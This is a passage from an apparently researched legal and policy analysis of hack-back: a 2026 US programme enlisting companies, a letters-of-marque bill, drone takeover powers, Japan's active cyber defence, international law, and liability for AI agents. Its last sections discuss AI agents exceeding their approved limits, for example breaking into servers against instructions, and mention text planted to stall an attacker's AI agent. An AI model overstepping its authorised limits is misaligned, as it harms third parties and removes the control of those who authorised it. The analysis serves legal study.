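Kikta called it "farcical" to expect companies to attribute attacks better than the National Security Agency, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). CSIS, by contrast, credits some large companies with intelligence capabilities close to a state's. Both views have some merit, because a cloud provider may be the first to notice an attack and know which of its own machines are involved, but it has no special insight into whether a foreign government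 ordered it.

Nick Leiserson of the same institute sees a conflict between speed and coordination. Companies are supposed to help the government act faster, but each operation must first be checked so that it does not ruin an investigation or a spying operation against the same gang, and this uses up the time they were meant to save.

Companies have their own reasons not to take part. The US government cannot protect them from foreign courts, and Bailey thinks "they're buying a lot of risk without much protection". They may also lose some of their current legal powers, because some laws let a service provider act to protect itself but not as the government's proxy. CSIS reports that companies fear retribution against their staff, particularly from drug cartels.

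CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and giving participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year. The pilot is a good idea because the government could return a wallet it had seized by mistake. Blanket protection is a worse idea, because fear of a lawsuit is one of the few things that would make a company check carefully who owns its target.

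The armed forces may also give contractors a larger role. Only uniformed personnel now carry out the military's hacking, often with tools that contractors supply. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let contractors gain and keep access to an adversary's systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026). They would work under direct military control and could not disrupt or destroy anything, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June. Companies in the August programme could do both.

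### Senator Lee's letters of marque

A letter of marque was a government licence for a private ship to capture enemy vessels. Most naval powers gave up the practice in the Paris Declaration of 1856, but the United States did not sign it, and the US Constitution still lets Congress grant the letters. On 15 July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would let the president issue them to hackers. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

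The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The holder of a letter of marque would post a bond, log every action and do only what the mission required. The president could take up to 15% of any recovered assets to fund bounties. Targets would be foreign individuals and entities responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, and the summary includes no exception for foreign governments. Lee says the privateers would raid "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries".

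The bill would give hackers far more freedom than the August memorandum. The summary does not mention government approval of each operation, and the bill would bar lawsuits over actions that a letter authorises. Letter holders could not "knowingly" target US citizens, but this limit would do little to protect an American whose hijacked server looked foreign. Paying hackers from what they seize would also encourage them to choose rich targets over dangerous ones. The bill at least settles payment and legal protection, which the memorandum leaves open, but mostly in ways that disadvantage people hit by mistake.

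### Who may take control of a drone

US law on drones is more specific. Since 2018, section 124n of title 6 of the US Code has let the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department act against a drone that poses a credible threat to certain protected sites and events. They may intercept its signals, disrupt its control link, take control of it, seize it or destroy it. The section exempts them from the CFAA, the wiretapping laws and the laws against aircraft piracy and sabotage. The Defense and Energy departments have similar powers for their own sites.

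Congress amended the section in December 2025 through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law. State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies can now use these powers too, under the conditions in the July 2026 rule. The section gives no such power to stadium owners or companies that run airports, so they have to call an authorised agency.

Since 2021, article L213-2 of France's internal security code has let state services disable or neutralise a drone's radio equipment when a threat is imminent or to keep the drone out of a prohibited zone. Jamming clearly fits this wording. Landing a drone by imitating its controller fits less easily, because the drone's radio keeps working. American police have a clearer basis for takeover, since their statute lists taking control of the drone as a separate power.

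### Japan's state-run model

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed legislation on "active cyber defence". It lets the police enter and neutralise a server used for an attack if serious harm would otherwise follow. The prime minister can also order the armed forces to do so when a foreign actor mounts a highly organised attack on important systems. Private companies do not carry out these operations. Operators of essential infrastructure must report intrusions, and the government may collect technical data, such as internet addresses, from traffic that crosses Japan's borders.

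An independent commission must approve each operation in advance, or review it afterwards if there was no time to ask. Officials must also consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. Police and military operations under the legislation are due to start on 1 October 2026, and the collection of traffic data is due to start by November 2027.

This model has two advantages over the American programme. The people who approve an operation do not belong to the organisation that wants to carry it out, and nobody earns a fee for proposing a target. Its drawback is that Japan can do only what its police and soldiers have the skills to do. Emergency operations may also be a weakness, since nearly every attack in progress looks like an emergency.

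### The rules between states

A law that permits an operation at home does not make it lawful abroad. Under international law, a state may not use police powers on another state's territory without consent. Governments disagree about whether this rule covers hacking. Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids entering a computer in another country, while France's defence ministry stated in 2019 that breaking into French systems may violate French sovereignty. An operation that destroys equipment would be hard to defend on either view, but one that only copies a log might be lawful on the British view and unlawful on the French.

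A state that does break an obligation may still be able to justify this as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act against a state that has broken international law, intended to make it stop. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A countermeasure must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should be reversible where possible. Before acting, the injured state normally has to demand that the other state stop, though it can skip some of the formalities in urgent cases. Only states can take countermeasures, so a company cannot justify hack-back this way.

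Countermeasures require the most attribution. The injured state has to show which machine attacked it and that another state is responsible for the attack. If it is wrong, it has no legal defence, because a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril", in the Commission's words. Even if the attribution is correct, a countermeasure excuses only the breach of obligations owed to the responsible state. If Russian intelligence attacks through a rented server in Amsterdam, wiping that server may still violate the rights of the Netherlands.

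The August programme targets groups that the US government presumes to be independent of any state. This presumption makes operations easier to approve in Washington, but it also removes one of their main justifications under international law, because countermeasures are lawful only against a state. The United States could argue that the country where a group operates broke international law by failing to stop it, but governments disagree on how far a state's duty to stop such groups extends.

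A government may plead necessity, even if no state is to blame for the threat, when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, provided the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. An expert panel that advised Japan's government in 2024 pointed to necessity as a possible basis for neutralising servers. The plea fits an attack about to shut down a power grid much better than a theft of files. The defender may not need to know who ordered the attack, but it must identify the right machine and know what else runs on it. Hacking the machine is not the only way to stop the attack if the hosting company would switch it off on request.

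The United States would probably also be responsible for its contractors' mistakes. A state is responsible for what private parties do on its instructions or under its control, and the programme promises "complete oversight and control" of the companies. The same arrangement that may protect a company under the CFAA would therefore lead other governments to treat the company's errors as acts of the United States.

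### Three cases

| Action | An American company acting alone | An authorised US agency | Effects in another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a drone | Unlawful, even over its own site | Lawful against a credible threat to a protected site or event | A problem if the drone crosses a border |
| Stalling an agent inside the company's network | Probably lawful | Lawful | Unlikely to break any rule if it only wastes time |
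| Entering the machine the agent runs on | Unlawful without the owner's consent | Possible with a warrant or other legal authority | Needs the other state's consent or a justification |

A state that lands a drone on its own territory does not need to justify this as a countermeasure or by necessity, because it has sovereignty over its airspace. It also does not have to know who sent the drone. An officer who mistakes a television crew's drone for a threat and lands it may still have acted lawfully if the threat looked credible at the time. Diverting a drone is legally riskier because the drone may cross a border.

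The law is least settled on stalling an agent. The CFAA forbids intentionally damaging a computer by causing the "transmission" of information, and it defines damage to include impaired availability of a program. A prosecutor could argue that text written to stall an agent impairs the availability of the attacker's program. The defender has the better argument, because the company left the file on its own server and the intruder chose to take it. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

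The law is much clearer about entering the agent's host computer, which a defender may not do without permission. This holds even if the agent itself runs the defender's program, as it did in the Mantis experiments, because an agent cannot consent for the computer's owner. A company can ask the owner or the hosting provider for permission, or go to the police.

The August programme would have been of little use to Hugging Face, because it covers only foreign groups and the agents were OpenAI's. If the directors had approved an operation by mistake, the company carrying it out would have had to stop and report once it discovered that it was inside the systems of Modal, an American business.

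### When an AI agent makes the decision

A company cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the decision to software. Raghavan and colleagues warn that liability for an AI agent's unauthorised action could fall on the network's operator, the software's developer and the organisation that deployed it. They do not say how a court would divide that liability.

The CFAA is hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a server, because the Act's main offences require intent. An employee who breaks into the wrong server still meant to enter a server without permission. If an AI agent does so against its instructions, the company can argue that it never intended the break-in. That defence would fail if the company had told the agent to pursue intruders wherever they went, but it might succeed if the company had told the agent to stay inside the network.

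Intent also matters to the victim, who can sue under the CFAA only if somebody violated it. The Act bars claims for negligently designed software, and this protects the developer. The victim could still sue for ordinary negligence under state law, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. If a defender wrecks someone's server by mistake, the owner may therefore have a weaker case when an AI agent made the decision than when a person did.

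Companies in the August programme face the opposite danger, that their AI agents will act without the government's authority. The Supreme Court recently held, in a case about the military contractor Fluor, that contractors do not share the government's immunity for conduct the government did not order or authorise. Cooper and Chertoff conclude that an AI agent that exceeds its approved limits would be acting outside government supervision and could expose the company to large claims. The memorandum requires written approval for each operation but does not mention AI agents, so it leaves open how many steps of an operation an agent may choose. The more freedom an agent has, the harder it will be to show that the government authorised what it did.

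From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. If a faulty defence agent wiped a company's server, the company would still have to rely on national negligence or contract law.

International law has no special rule for AI agents. A state is responsible for its police and armed forces even when they exceed their orders, and would presumably be responsible for software they use. Its responsibility is much less clear when a contractor's AI agent exceeds its orders, because the state may deny that it controlled that particular act. The US government could then disown an operation that harmed a foreign victim, while the company argues that it was working for the government.
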